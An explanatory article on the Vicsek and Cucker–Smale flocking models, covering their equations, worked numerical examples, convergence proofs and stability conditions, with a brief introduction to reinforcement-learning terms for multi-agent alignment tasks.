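# Vicsek and Cucker–Smale flocking models and their use in multi-agent learning

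## What are the Vicsek and Cucker–Smale models?

The Vicsek and Cucker–Smale models are mathematical descriptions of collective motion, the coordinated movement of many individuals, such as birds, fish or bacteria, without a leader. In both models, each individual, called an agent, adjusts its velocity to the velocities of others. The physicist Tamás Vicsek and his colleagues introduced the first model in 1995 to study how order arises despite noise. The mathematicians Felipe Cucker and Steve Smale introduced the second in 2007 to prove under what conditions a flock settles on one velocity. Researchers have since turned both into test problems for machine learning, in which agents must learn a rule of movement instead of following a fixed one.

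Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, had earlier made simulated birds flock for computer animation using three rules. De Lamo, Miguel and Pastor-Satorras (2026), in *Statistical Physics of Fish Collective Motion*, call these rules separation (avoid collisions), alignment (match the velocity of neighbours) and cohesion (stay close to them). The Vicsek and Cucker–Smale models keep only alignment. Their agents are points that can pass through each other, and no force pulls back an agent that strays.

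### The Vicsek model

Vicsek, Czirók and colleagues, in *Novel type of phase transition in a system of self-driven particles*, scattered N agents at random over a square of side L and gave each a random heading θ_i. All agents move at the same constant speed v, so an agent can steer but cannot speed up or slow down. Time runs in steps of length 1. At each step all agents update together:

x_i(t+1) = x_i(t) + v_i(t)

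θ_i(t+1) = arctan(mean of sin θ_j / mean of cos θ_j) + Δθ_i

Here x_i is the position of agent i, and v_i is its velocity, with length v and direction θ_i. The two means include every agent j within distance r of agent i, as well as agent i itself. The last term, Δθ_i, is a random turn drawn uniformly between −η/2 and η/2 for each agent at every step. The noise strength η is measured in radians. At η = 0 there is no noise, and at η = 2π the new heading is completely random.

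The square has periodic boundaries, so an agent that leaves on the right comes back in on the left, and distances are measured across the edges. Vicsek and colleagues took r as the unit of length and mostly used v = 0.03, so an agent needs about 33 steps to travel one radius. The remaining free parameters are the noise, the density N/L² and the speed, and they found that the speed made no difference between 0.003 and 0.3. At high density and low noise, nearly all agents ended up moving in the same direction, which was not set in advance.

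As an example of one step, suppose three agents are all within r of each other and have headings of 0°, 30° and 90°. The cosines of these headings are 1, 0.866 and 0, with a mean of 0.622, and the sines are 0, 0.5 and 1, with a mean of 0.5. The average heading is the angle whose tangent is 0.5/0.622, which is 38.8°. It is the same for all three agents because they have the same neighbours. With η = 0.2, the random turn is at most 0.1 radians, or 5.7°, to either side. If the turns are +2°, −4° and +5°, the new headings are 40.8°, 34.8° and 43.8°. The agents move along their old headings during this step and along the new ones in the next.

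A plain average of the three angles would have given 40°, which is close enough to make the sines and cosines look like a needless complication. They are there for cases like 350° and 10°. Two agents with these headings fly almost the same way, yet the plain average of the numbers is 180°, the exact opposite. Averaging sines and cosines gives 0°. (The ratio alone cannot tell 40° from 220°, so working code also has to check the signs of the two means.)

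Takahashi, Mitsui and colleagues (2026), in *Absence of O(2) symmetry in the Vicsek model*, argue that the 1995 formula depends on which direction is set as zero, because the computed angle jumps by a full turn at 180°. When they re-centred all angles on 180° before every step, their 1,600 simulated agents did not settle into a common direction. But a full turn does not change a direction, and the re-centring uses the plain average of the angles. The result seems to reflect a problem with doing arithmetic on angles more than a flaw in the alignment rule.

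Later papers change some details of the model. Ginelli (2015), in *The Physics of the Vicsek Model*, moves each agent along its new heading instead of its old one, and notes that such differences typically do not matter for the physics. Duan, Chaté and colleagues (2026), in *Coexistence phase of the two-dimensional Vicsek model*, do the same. They also simulate a continuous-time version, in which an agent turns at a rate equal to the average of sin(θ_k − θ_j) over its neighbours k, plus noise, and they see the same phenomena in both. The difference in noise scale is more likely to cause mistakes. Both papers multiply η by a random number between −π and π, so their η = 1 is 2π on the 1995 scale, and their η = 0.32 is about 2 radians.

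### The Cucker–Smale model

Cucker and Smale (2007), in *Emergent Behavior in Flocks*, took Vicsek's model as a starting point and let agents adjust their whole velocity, speed included. In continuous time, and with the normalisation that Choi, Ha and Li (2016), in *Emergent dynamics of the Cucker-Smale flocking model and its variants*, use, the equations are:

dx_i/dt = v_i

dv_i/dt = (K/N) Σ_j ψ(|x_j − x_i|)(v_j − v_i)

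ψ(r) = (1 + r²)^(−β)

The first line defines velocity as the rate at which position changes. The second gives the acceleration of agent i, which is proportional to a sum over every other agent j. Each term in the sum is j's velocity minus i's, multiplied by the communication weight ψ. The constant K sets the strength of the coupling, and dividing by N keeps the acceleration from growing merely because the group is larger.

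In the third line, r is the distance between two agents, no longer a fixed radius. The weight is 1 at distance zero, and the decay exponent β sets how quickly it falls as the distance grows. Two agents 10 units apart influence each other at 32% of full strength when β = 0.25 and at 1% when β = 1. The weight never reaches zero, so every agent always influences every other. Some papers, as Choi and colleagues point out, write the exponent as β/2, so their β is twice the one in this formula.

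Suppose two agents fly along a line at velocities 1 and 3, with K = 1, and are so close together that ψ is practically 1. The slower one accelerates at (1/2)(3 − 1) = 1 and the faster one at −1. These accelerations cancel, so the average velocity stays at 2 while both agents' velocities approach it.

Ha and Tadmor (2008), in *From particle to kinetic and hydrodynamic descriptions of flocking*, give the general argument. Add up the accelerations of all agents:

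Σ_i dv_i/dt = (K/N) Σ_i Σ_j ψ(|x_j − x_i|)(v_j − v_i)

The double sum includes every pair of agents twice, once in each order. Swapping the order reverses the sign of the velocity difference but does not change the distance or the weight, which depends on the distance. The two terms therefore cancel, so the whole sum is zero and the average velocity v̄ = (1/N) Σ_i v_i never changes.

In the Cucker–Smale model, the centre of the group moves in a straight line at constant speed, even when individual agents swerve. If the agents reach a common velocity, it must therefore be the average of their initial velocities. The main theorem of *Emergent behavior in flocks* guarantees that they reach one from every starting state only when β is below 1/2.

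The cancellation happens only if each pair of agents give each other equal weight. Choi and colleagues describe a variant by Sebastien Motsch and Eitan Tadmor that divides each agent's sum by that agent's own total weight instead of by N. An agent in a crowd and an agent at the edge then respond to each other with unequal strength, so the average velocity can change.

### Where the two models differ

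Vicsek agents adjust only their heading, whereas Cucker–Smale agents adjust their full velocity. In this respect, the later Cucker–Smale model is closer to that of Reynolds, who defined velocity as heading and speed together.

The models also differ in who influences whom. In the Vicsek model, an agent gives equal weight to all neighbours within distance r and ignores any agent farther away. The interaction graph, the network of who influences whom at a given moment, therefore gains and loses links as the agents move. Cucker and Smale point out that this makes convergence hard to prove, because earlier proofs for Vicsek's rule had to assume something about the entire future sequence of graphs. In their own model, the graph is always complete and only the weights change, so conditions on the starting state are enough to prove convergence. They call this assumption an idealization, since it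 means that every bird in a flock has some influence on every other, no matter how far apart they are.

The Vicsek update also adds noise, in the form of a random turn at every step. The Cucker–Smale equations above have no random term, so the starting state determines all later motion.

The Vicsek model does not conserve the average velocity either. In the three-agent example, the average velocity has length 0.80v before the step and, without noise, length v afterwards, because all three agents then point the same way. Ginelli's physical interpretation is that the agents move over a surface or through a viscous medium, which absorbs the momentum. The direction of the average can also change without noise. If only the agents at 0° and 30° are within range of each other, both turn to 15° while the third stays at 90°, and the average's direction changes from 38.8° to 38.2°.

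Brambati, Fava and Ginelli (2022), in *Signatures of directed and spontaneous flocking*, calculated that noise makes the mean heading of a well-ordered Vicsek flock follow a random walk. After t steps, the mean squared change of heading is about η²t/(12N), where η is the noise strength and N is the number of agents, so larger flocks hold their course longer. In a simulation with about 130,000 agents and η ≈ 1.13, the heading diffused about 20% faster than the formula predicts, with a typical change of about 6° after 10,000 steps. For 100 agents at the same noise, the formula gives a typical change of more than half a turn in that time, so a small flock can stay well aligned and still end up heading in any direction.

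### Measuring order, and what counts as a flock

Polar order, Φ, measures how well headings agree. Shrink or stretch each agent's velocity to length 1, average the resulting arrows, and take the length of the average:

Φ = |(1/N) Σ_i v_i/|v_i||

Φ is 1 if all headings agree. The three agents at 0°, 30° and 90° have Φ = 0.80, and after the noisy step above they have Φ = 0.998. Random headings do not give exactly zero, because a finite number of them never quite cancels. Ginelli puts Φ for random headings at about 1/√N, where N is the number of agents. That is 0.01 for 10,000 agents but 0.32 for ten, so a Φ of 0.3 in a group of ten is no evidence of order.

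Velocity variance measures how well whole velocities agree:

Var = (1/N) Σ_i |v_i − v̄|²

The velocity variance, Var, is zero when all velocities are equal. If every agent has the same speed v, then Var = v²(1 − Φ²), so Var and Φ can each be calculated from the other. Vicsek agents all have the same speed, so equal headings mean equal velocities.

When speeds vary, Φ and the variance can disagree. If two agents fly due east at speeds 1 and 3, their headings agree perfectly and Φ = 1, but the variance is 1 and the gap between them changes by 2 units per unit of time. Conversely, if agents move in random directions at speed 0.01, Φ is close to zero, but the variance is at most 0.0001, which looks like near-perfect agreement unless one compares it with the typical speed.

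Neither measure depends on the agents' positions. Choi and colleagues define flocking by two conditions, both of which must hold: the difference between any two agents' velocities shrinks to zero over time, and the distance between any two agents stays below a fixed bound. The first condition doesn't guarantee the second, because velocities can converge so slowly that the distance between agents grows without bound.

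Choi and colleagues work out a case with two agents on a line and a weight of the form 1/(1 + r)^b. If b = 2 and K = 1, and the agents start 1 unit apart and initially separate at a rate of 1/2, the distance between them at time t is √(4 + 2t) − 1, and the rate of separation is 1/√(4 + 2t). At t = 10,000 the velocities differ by only 0.007, but the agents are 140 units apart. Their velocities converge, but they never form a flock because the distance between them grows without limit.

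Noise keeps velocity differences in the Vicsek model from ever vanishing, so flocking there has a looser meaning: sustained common motion of a group that stays together. The distance condition is always met in the periodic square, because no two agents can be further apart than half the diagonal. A high Φ in such a square therefore shows alignment but is not evidence that the group would stay together in open space.

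### The vocabulary of learning

Both models fix in advance the rule for how agents move, whereas in reinforcement learning a program searches for a good rule by trial and error.

The *state* is everything the simulation needs to compute the next step, which for a flock means all positions and velocities. A single agent usually has access to much less. Its *observation* might be the average heading of the agents within radius r, relative to its own heading. Its *action* might be to turn 10° left, turn 10° right or fly straight on. After each step the agent receives a *reward*, a number computed by a formula that the task's designer chose. A reward that depends on how well velocities or headings agree is an alignment reward. The agent's *policy* is the rule by which it picks an action from its observation. The Vicsek update is an untrained policy in this sense.

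Training usually aims to maximize the sum R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and so on. The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, the eleventh reward counts about 35% as much as the first.

A *Q-table* is the simplest thing to train. It has a row for every possible observation and a column for every action. Each cell holds an estimate of the discounted sum of rewards that follows if the agent takes that action now and the actions with the highest estimates afterwards. After each step, the program moves that step's cell a small part of the way towards a target, which is the reward received plus γ times the best entry in the row for the new observation. If the cell holds 2, the reward is 1, the best new entry is 3 and γ is 0.9, the target is 3.7, and a program that moves cells a tenth of the way changes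 the 2 to 2.17. This works well as long as observations are coarse. With headings in bins of 10° and three possible turns, a table for one relative heading needs 108 cells, while a table for the separate headings of five neighbours needs about 181 million.

*Policy gradient* methods don't use the table. A neural network takes the observation and outputs a probability for each action, and training adjusts the network so that actions with better-than-expected results become more probable. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which OpenAI researchers published in 2017, collects a batch of experience with the current policy and uses it for several such adjustments. PPO removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction, commonly 20%, of its value at the start of the batch, so that one lucky batch does not ruin the policy.

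Learning becomes harder when several agents learn at once. The standard convergence proofs for Q-tables assume that the same action in the same situation always leads to the same outcomes with the same probabilities. Other learners break that assumption because they are part of the situation and their behaviour keeps changing. For example, suppose two agents have headings of 0° and 90° and are rewarded for alignment. As long as the second flies straight, the best move for the first is to turn the full 90°, and it can learn this reliably. But if the second has meanwhile learned to turn to the first's heading, they swap headings and are as far from alignment as before, even though each learned the correct response to the other's earlier behaviour. The Vicsek rule avoids the swap because each agent includes its own heading in the average, so without noise both turn to 45°.

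## When do Cucker–Smale agents reach a common velocity?

In the Cucker–Smale model, alignment weakens as agents move apart. If they separate quickly, their influence on each other may become too weak for them to reach a common velocity. Whether they form a flock depends on how quickly the communication weight falls with distance and, for larger values of the decay exponent β, on their initial positions and velocities.

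### The 2007 theorem

Cucker and Smale proved that if β is below 1/2, the agents form a flock from every starting state. If β is 1/2 or more, the theorem guarantees this only when the starting positions and velocities satisfy an explicit inequality.

Whenever the theorem applies, the agents also settle into a fixed formation, because the vector between any two agents tends to a limit. Adeleke and Leslie (2026), in *Unidirectional Entropic Solutions of the Pressureless Euler Alignment System*, call this crystallization. The model does not set a spacing between agents, so the final formation depends on the initial conditions.

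For larger β, Cucker and Smale (2006) describe the inequality in *The Mathematics of Emergence* as a trade-off between the agents' initial positions and velocities. The more widely the agents are scattered at the start, the closer their velocities must be for the theorem to guarantee a common velocity. Above a critical spread of velocities, the theorem gives no guarantee, even if all the agents start at the same point.

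What was new in 2007 is that one can check these conditions before the motion begins. For Vicsek's rule without noise, Ali Jadbabaie, Jie Lin and Stephen Morse had proved in 2003 that the headings converge if, for example, the interaction graph is connected at every step, but that depends on the very headings one wants to predict. With a graph that is always complete, Cucker and Smale only had to show that the weights do not fall too far. (Incomplete and one-way graphs bring much of the difficulty back.)

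Their proof limits the spread of the agents in terms of itself. Let z be 1 plus the largest value that the squared position spread has reached so far. Since no two agents have been farther apart than z allows, their influence on each other has a minimum strength, velocity differences decay at a minimum rate, and the agents can drift only so far. The result is an inequality of the form

z ≤ a z^(2β) + b

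where a grows with the initial velocity differences and b with the initial position spread. If 2β is below 1, the right side grows more slowly than the left, so z cannot become large. If 2β is above 1 and the start is suitable, the inequality allows small values of z and very large ones but none in between. Because z changes continuously, it cannot jump across the gap, and a group that starts on the small side stays there. At 2β = 1, both sides grow in proportion to z, and the inequality limits z only if a is below 1. That is why the 2007 theorem needed a condition on the start at exactly β = 1/2.

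Ha and Tadmor removed this condition in 2008, but their bound on the velocity differences at β = 1/2 shrinks only as a power of time. In *A Simple Proof of the Cucker-Smale Flocking Dynamics and Mean-Field Limit*, Ha and Liu (2009) obtained exponential decay at β = 1/2 as well, with an argument short enough to give in full.

### A proof from two inequalities

Ha and Liu describe the whole group by two numbers. Let x_c be the average position and v̄ the average velocity, and define

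X = √(Σ_i |x_i − x_c|²)

V = √(Σ_i |v_i − v̄|²)

X measures how far the agents are spread out, and V measures how much their velocities differ. V² is N times the velocity variance. If V tends to zero while X stays bounded, the agents form a flock.

X cannot grow faster than V. Differentiating X² gives

d(X²)/dt = 2 Σ_i (x_i − x_c)·(v_i − v̄) ≤ 2XV

where the last step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The left side equals 2X dX/dt, so dX/dt ≤ V.

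The second inequality concerns the decay of V. Inserting the Cucker–Smale equation into the derivative of V², and pairing each term with its mirror image as in the proof that the average velocity is constant, gives

d(V²)/dt = −(K/N) Σ_i Σ_j ψ(|x_j − x_i|) |v_j − v_i|²

Every term in the sum is positive or zero, so V never increases. To find out how fast it falls, one needs a lower limit on the weights. The distance between two agents is at most √2 X, because |x_i − x_j|² ≤ 2|x_i − x_c|² + 2|x_j − x_c|² ≤ 2X². As ψ falls with distance, each weight is at least ψ(√2 X). The squared velocity differences, added up over all i and j, come to 2N V². Together these give d(V²)/dt ≤ −2K ψ(√2 X) V², or

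dV/dt ≤ −K ψ(√2 X) V

(Ha and Liu print ψ(2X) and K/N in place of ψ(√2 X) and K. The constants here follow from estimates by Ha and Tadmor and give a weaker condition on the start.)

Now consider the quantity

E(t) = V(t) + K ∫ ψ(√2 s) ds, integrated from s = X(0) to s = X(t)

The integral changes at the rate ψ(√2 X) dX/dt, which is at most ψ(√2 X)V. The second term of E therefore rises at a rate of at most Kψ(√2 X)V, while V falls at a rate of at least Kψ(√2 X)V, so E never increases. The integral is zero at t = 0, so E(0) = V(0) and E(t) ≤ V(0) for all t ≥ 0.

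Ha and Liu compare V to kinetic energy and the integral to potential energy. The group can spread out only by using up velocity differences, and it has only V(0) of them to use. Suppose that

V(0) < K ∫ ψ(√2 s) ds, integrated from s = X(0) to infinity

Then there is a finite spread X_M at which the integral from X(0) to X_M, times K, equals V(0). X cannot exceed X_M, since E would then be larger than V(0). Every weight therefore stays at or above ψ(√2 X_M), and the inequality for V gives

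V(t) ≤ V(0) exp(−K ψ(√2 X_M) t)

So X is bounded, V decays exponentially, and the agents form a flock.

Only the integral depends on β. For large s, ψ(√2 s) is close to a constant times s^(−2β), so the integral up to infinity diverges exactly when β ≤ 1/2. The right side of the condition is then infinite, and every start satisfies it. For β > 1/2, the integral is finite, and only some starts satisfy the condition.

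### Two agents on a line

Solving for the relative speed of two agents on a line at any separation shows what happens when the condition fails. Cucker and Smale used such a pair, with a slightly simplified weight, to show that the bound of 1/2 is essentially the best possible.

Take K = 1 and β = 1, and let both agents start at the same point. Let x be the second agent's position minus the first's, and v the difference between their velocities. Each agent accelerates towards the other's velocity at (1/2)ψ times the difference, so the difference shrinks at the full rate:

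dv/dt = −v/(1 + x²)

Since v is the rate of change of x, the right side is minus the rate of change of arctan x. The sum v + arctan x is therefore constant, and with x = 0 at the start,

v(t) = v(0) − arctan x(t)

If the agents start with a relative speed of 1, the gap x between them grows as arctan x approaches 1. The gap settles at tan 1 ≈ 1.56, and the relative speed falls to zero. If they start with a relative speed of 2, arctan x would have to reach 2 for the relative speed to fall to zero, but it never exceeds π/2 ≈ 1.57. The relative speed therefore falls only to about 0.43, and the gap grows without limit. If they start with a relative speed of exactly π/2, the relative speed tends to zero, but so slowly that the gap grows roughly as √(2t), so the agents do not form a flock.

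Alignment can reduce the relative speed of two agents by at most K times the area under the weight curve as they move from zero distance to infinity. For every β above 1/2, this limit is finite, and a pair whose initial relative speed exceeds it never flocks. The unconditional result therefore cannot be extended beyond β = 1/2.

For β of 1/2 or less, the amount is infinite, but agreement can take very long. The same calculation for K = 1 and a starting relative speed of 10 gives:

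| β | Final gap | Time for the remaining relative speed to fall by 63%, near the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.25 | about 31 | about 5.6 |
| 0.5 | about 11,000 | about 11,000 |
| 1 | none | never; a relative speed of 8.43 remains |

At β = 0.5, the agents would still have a relative speed of about 1.6 after 1,000 time units. Anyone who stopped a simulation then might conclude that the agents do not flock.

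For two agents moving directly apart, Ha and Liu's condition with the constants above is exact, because both inequalities in the proof become equalities. The explicit condition in *The Mathematics of Emergence* is much stricter. For the same two agents with β = 1, it guarantees flocking only if their relative speed is below 1/4, about a sixth of the true threshold.

Even the sharper condition is sufficient but not necessary, because it depends only on the sizes of X and V, not on whether agents are approaching or separating. Suppose the second agent starts 1 unit behind the first and approaches it at a relative speed of 2. The condition allows only speeds up to π/2 − π/4 ≈ 0.79 at that distance. But v + arctan x is 2 − π/4 ≈ 1.21, which is below π/2, so the second agent overtakes the first and the gap settles at about 2.7. The condition leaves out the relative speed that the agents lose before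 they pass each other. For larger groups, Ko (2020) notes that Cucker and Smale's work left open both a necessary condition for flocking and the case in which only some of the agents flock together.

### What a flock recovers from

Suppose the agents have reached a common velocity and something pushes one of them. If β is 1/2 or less, they will reach a common velocity again however large the push, because the theorem applies to any starting state, including the one just after the push. The new common velocity will differ from the old one, because the push changes the agents' average velocity and, as Ha and Tadmor show, interactions between agents leave that average unchanged.

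For example, suppose 100 agents fly east at speed 1 and a gust adds a northward velocity of 10 to one of them. The flock's average velocity then has a northward component of 0.1. Once the agents share a velocity again, they all fly 5.7° north of east, and they keep that course until something else pushes them. Pushes in random directions would make the course wander, much as noise does in a Vicsek flock. The Cucker–Smale model is therefore stable in the sense that velocity differences decay, but it doesn't return the flock to an earlier course.

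The agents also do not return to their earlier formation, so if β is above 1/2, each push that spreads a flock out makes it easier to break. The pair with β = 1 that started at a relative speed of 1 ended up 1.56 apart, where arctan x = 1. From there, alignment can remove at most another π/2 − 1 ≈ 0.57 of relative speed. A second outward push of 0.6 would therefore separate them permanently, although they stayed together after a first push of 1.

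### Why time steps must be small

Simulations advance in steps, and the theorem for continuous time does not carry over to steps of any length. With a step of length h, the update is

x_i(t+h) = x_i(t) + h v_i(t)

v_i(t+h) = v_i(t) + h (K/N) Σ_j ψ(|x_j − x_i|)(v_j − v_i)

For two agents, each step multiplies the velocity difference by 1 − hKψ. Carrillo, Fornasier and colleagues derive the same factor, in different notation, in *Asymptotic Flocking Dynamics for the Kinetic Cucker-Smale Model*. If hKψ is below 1, the difference shrinks and keeps its sign. Between 1 and 2, both agents overshoot the average of their two velocities, so the difference changes sign at each step but still shrinks. At exactly 2, the difference changes sign but stays the same size, and above 2 it grows.

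Cucker and Smale constructed a two-agent example in which the velocity difference changes sign at every step, forever. One such case has h = 1, K = 4 and β = 1, with a starting gap of x = −1 and a velocity difference of v = 2. The distance is 1, so ψ = 1/2 and the first step multiplies the velocity difference by 1 − 4/2 = −1. After that step, the gap is −1 + 2 = 1 and the velocity difference is −2. The distance is again 1, so the next step restores the starting state. In continuous time, the same two agents would flock, because 4 times the area under the weight curve is more than enough to remove a relative speed of 2.

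How small the step h must be depends on the proof. Cucker and Smale's slides on the theorem, *Emergent Behavior on Flocks*, use steps of length 1 and require the coupling K to be below about 1/√N in the normalisation used here, or about 0.1 for 100 agents. For β above 1/2, Cucker and Smale add a further limit on h in *The Mathematics of Emergence*, which becomes stricter the more the agents' initial positions and velocities differ.

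Ha and Liu's argument leads to a simpler condition, hK ≤ 1, which is enough for any number of agents. Under this condition, each new velocity is a weighted average of the old ones, and each step multiplies V by at most 1 − hKψ(√2 X). Meanwhile, X grows by at most hV. Because ψ falls with distance, K times the integral in E grows by at most hKψ(√2 X)V, which is no more than V loses. So E never increases in discrete time either, and the condition on the initial state is the same as before.

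### Very large and infinite groups

X and V are sums over agents, so they grow with the size of the group even if the agents are no more spread out. If β = 1 and the agents' root-mean-square distance from the centre is 1, the condition V(0) < K∫ψ limits their initial root-mean-square deviation from the average velocity to about 0.005K for 100 agents and 0.00005K for 10,000. For a fixed K, the condition therefore guarantees a common velocity in a large group only if the velocities are nearly equal at the start, though nothing suggests that large groups are that much harder to align.

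One can avoid this by replacing X and V with the largest distance and the largest velocity difference between any two agents, D_X and D_V. Consider the two agents whose velocities differ most. Along the direction of that difference, every other agent's velocity lies between theirs, and each weight is at least ψ(D_X). Their difference therefore falls at a rate of at least Kψ(D_X)D_V, while D_X grows at a rate of at most D_V. These are the same two inequalities as before, so the agents flock if

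D_V(0) < K ∫ ψ(r) dr, integrated from r = D_X(0) to infinity

The condition no longer depends on the number of agents. For example, if β = 1 and no two agents start more than 4 units apart, a group of any size will reach a common velocity as long as no two initial velocities differ by more than 0.24K.

Bounds of this kind carry over to the mean-field limit, in which a single distribution of positions and velocities describes infinitely many similar agents. Ha and Tadmor showed in 2008 that velocities converge in this limit for β up to 1/4. Carrillo and colleagues extended the range to 1/2, the same as for finite groups, and showed that differences in velocity decay exponentially at a rate that does not depend on the number of agents. Their proof requires all agents to start in a bounded region with bounded velocities.

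Ha, Wang and Yoon (2026), in a paper on long-term stability and the mean-field limit, studied the model without the first of these assumptions. If the initial positions are unbounded, as in a normal distribution, then at any time some agents are so far away that the rest have hardly influenced them. These agents still have almost their original velocities, so the largest velocity difference may never shrink. This can happen for any β above zero, including the values for which every finite group flocks.

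Ha and colleagues also show that the original model then loses uniform-in-time stability, which means that two solutions that start close together always stay within a fixed multiple of their initial distance. Their theorems compare only solutions with the same average velocity. This restriction is necessary because two flocks with different average velocities keep moving apart, by one unit every 1,000 time units if the difference is 0.001.

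Stability can be restored by making the weight depend on the average distance between all pairs of agents, so that every pair has the same weight at a given moment. Under a condition that again compares the initial velocity spread with an integral of the weight, the modified model is provably stable uniformly in time and has a mean-field limit that holds uniformly in time. This limit means that a large enough finite group stays as close to the infinite one as desired at all times. Error bounds that grow with time cannot show this, so they cannot settle whether the two end up in the same state. However, neighbours in the modified model influence each other no more than distant agents do, so it loses much of what the original weight was meant to describe.

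Adeleke and Leslie study a continuous crowd in which everyone moves along parallel lines, possibly at different speeds. Agents on the same line can collide, and they then stick together. The crowd settles into a fixed shape at an exponential rate that does not depend on the number of agents. It can do so even if agents do not respond to those directly ahead of or behind them, as long as they influence agents to the side strongly enough and the crowd is wide enough.

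### Agreement in finite time

In all these results, the velocities keep approaching each other but never become equal, because agents respond in proportion to the velocity difference and so respond more weakly as it shrinks. *Finite-Time Flocking of an Infinite Cucker-Smale Type Particle Model* (Ha, Wang and Zeng, 2026) replaces each component s of the velocity difference with sign(s)|s|^α, where α is between 0 and 1. This response is sublinear, meaning it grows less than in proportion to the difference. For α = 1/2 it is the square root, so a difference of 0.01 causes a response of 0.1, ten times as strong as in the original model.

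Suppose that the influence between agents is a constant 1, and let D be the largest difference in one velocity component. In the original model, D falls at the rate D, so a difference of 1 falls to 0.135 after 2 time units and never reaches zero. With the square root, D falls at the rate √D, so √D decreases by 1/2 per time unit. A difference of 1 reaches zero after 2 time units, and a difference of 0.01 after 0.2.

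Ha and colleagues prove finite-time flocking for infinitely many agents whose initial positions and velocities are bounded. Agents may differ in how strongly they influence others, as long as the total influence is finite. If the integral of the communication weight diverges, every such start leads to flocking in finite time, so for ψ the boundary is again β = 1/2. If the integral is finite, the initial positions and velocities must satisfy a further condition. The bound on the flocking time does not depend on the number of agents.

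When β is above 1/2, a sublinear response to velocity differences can make flocking easier or harder, because it is stronger than the original linear response for differences below 1 and weaker for differences above 1. For two agents that start at the same point with β = 1 and K = 1, the square-root response raises the relative speed below which they flock from 1.57 to 1.77. With K = 10, it lowers this threshold from 15.7 to 8.2, because it is weaker than the linear response at these higher speeds.

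Exact agreement also depends on time being continuous. In a simulation with a constant step h, two agents with a square-root response overshoot once their velocities are very close. With Kψ = 1, the velocity difference typically ends up alternating between +h²/4 and −h²/4, or ±0.0025 for h = 0.1. Smaller steps reduce this jitter but do not remove it.

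## What if agents see only some of the others, or some never adjust?

The convergence proofs for the Cucker–Smale model rely on every agent influencing every other, and on the two agents in each pair influencing each other equally. Birds and robots have limited sight, and some may lead without following. Without these assumptions, a group can break up permanently, or a single agent can determine where all the others go.

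### Agreement through neighbours

Jadbabaie, Lin and Morse (2003), in *Coordination of Groups of Mobile Autonomous Agents Using Nearest Neighbor Rules*, studied Vicsek's rule without noise. All headings converge to the same value if time can be divided into consecutive intervals of bounded length so that the links that occur during each interval, taken together, connect all the agents. The interaction graph does not have to connect everyone at any one moment.

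For example, suppose agents A, B and C have headings of 0°, 30° and 90°, and B's only neighbour alternates between A and C, starting with A. The first step turns A and B to 15°, and the second turns B and C to 52.5°. After four steps the headings are 33.75°, 43.1° and 43.1°, although A and C have never been neighbours.

The proof covers a simplified rule that averages headings as plain numbers, without sines and cosines. Hendrickx and Blondel, in *Convergence of Linear and Non-Linear Versions of Vicsek's Model*, proved convergence for Vicsek's actual rule too, if all initial headings lie within less than a half-circle. They also gave an example showing that, without this restriction, headings may never converge. Six agents start at 0°, 120°, 180°, 240°, 300° and 0°. Only agents 1 and 2 are in contact at the first step, only 2 and 3 at the next, and so on round to 6 and 1. Each contact joins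 two agents with headings 120° apart and turns both to the direction midway between them. After six steps every agent is back at its original heading, and the cycle repeats forever. Hendrickx and Blondel imposed these contacts by hand and could not construct such a cycle with contacts that depend on distance.

The bounded intervals turned out to be unnecessary. In *Multi-agent coordination using nearest neighbor rules*, Li and Wang (2004) link two agents in a graph if they are neighbours infinitely often, however rarely. The headings converge to one value if this graph is connected. Hendrickx and Blondel point out that each heading still converges when the graph is not connected, and that agents in the same connected part converge to the same heading.

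The agents' influence on each other must also stay above some minimum strength. In an example by Hendrickx and Blondel, two agents start at the same point with headings of 60° and −60° and always remain neighbours, but their influence on each other fades rapidly with distance. Their headings never come within 90° of each other.

One cannot check any of these conditions at the start, because the headings determine which agents will later be in range. Jadbabaie and colleagues explicitly ignore this dependence and allow the graph to change in any way that meets their condition.

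With noise, their condition fails. In *Small noise may diversify collective motion in Vicsek model*, Chen (2014) proved that, with probability 1, random turns will eventually keep part of the group out of contact for longer than any interval one picks. The group can still be ordered most of the time. According to *Noise-driven Synchronization of Vicsek Model in Mean* (2025), the largest heading difference at any given time, averaged over many runs, stays tiny if the noise is weak enough.

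### How a group splits in open space

Suppose the interaction radius is 1 and each agent moves 0.03 units per step. Five agents start at one point, all heading 5° north of east. Another five start together 1.1 units south of them, all heading 5° south of east. No agent has a neighbour in the other subgroup, so each averages five identical headings and keeps flying straight. The gap between the subgroups grows by 0.0052 units per step and reaches about 53 after 10,000 steps.

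Polar order stays at cos 5° = 0.996, so by that measure the agents form an almost perfect flock. If the subgroups had started 0.9 units apart, all ten agents would have turned due east at the first step and stayed together.

In a periodic square with sides of 10, the subgroups would come into range across the boundary after about 1,500 steps and then align. Alireza Tahbaz-Salehi and Ali Jadbabaie used such encounters to remove the connectivity assumption. Their agents move on a torus, which is equivalent to a periodic square.

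### How long it takes to settle

Chazelle (2009), in *The Convergence of Bird Flocking*, was the first to bound the time such a group takes to converge. In his model, agents average their velocities, both speed and direction, with those of neighbours within distance 1. Links are mutual, but two linked agents may give each other different weights. A small correction prevents tiny changes in distance from breaking links. Without it, a group could alternate forever between being one flock and two.

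Chazelle proved that for n agents, flocks stop splitting and every agent's direction is essentially fixed within n^O(n³) steps. If the unspecified constant in the exponent is 1, this is 10^1000 steps for ten agents. Flocks can still merge long after that. The bound on the time of the last merger is a tower of twos, 2^(2^(2^…)), whose height grows with the logarithm of n. A tower of height 4 equals 65,536, and one of height 5 has 19,729 digits.

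The number of steps can actually grow as a tower. Chazelle constructed starting states that, with a few tiny adjustments to the velocities along the way, need more steps than a tower of height log₂(n/2). Flocks on nearly parallel courses take very long to meet. Meanwhile, velocity differences within each flock shrink exponentially, so the next meeting can depend on an exponentially smaller difference and take exponentially longer.

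Chazelle and Karntikoon (2022), in *Quick Relaxation in Collective Motion*, avoided these delays by changing the rule for new links. Two agents in range form a link only if their velocities differ by more than a small threshold, so late encounters between almost parallel flocks no longer create links. If there are never more than m separate flocks and each neighbour has weight 1/n, the settling time grows at most like n^(3(m+2)), apart from logarithmic factors. For a group that always stays connected, this bound is n⁹.

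These are worst-case limits, and Chazelle notes that we can't draw conclusions about real birds from them. But they show that a simulation may not have reached its final state even if nothing has changed for a long time.

### Dividing by the influence received

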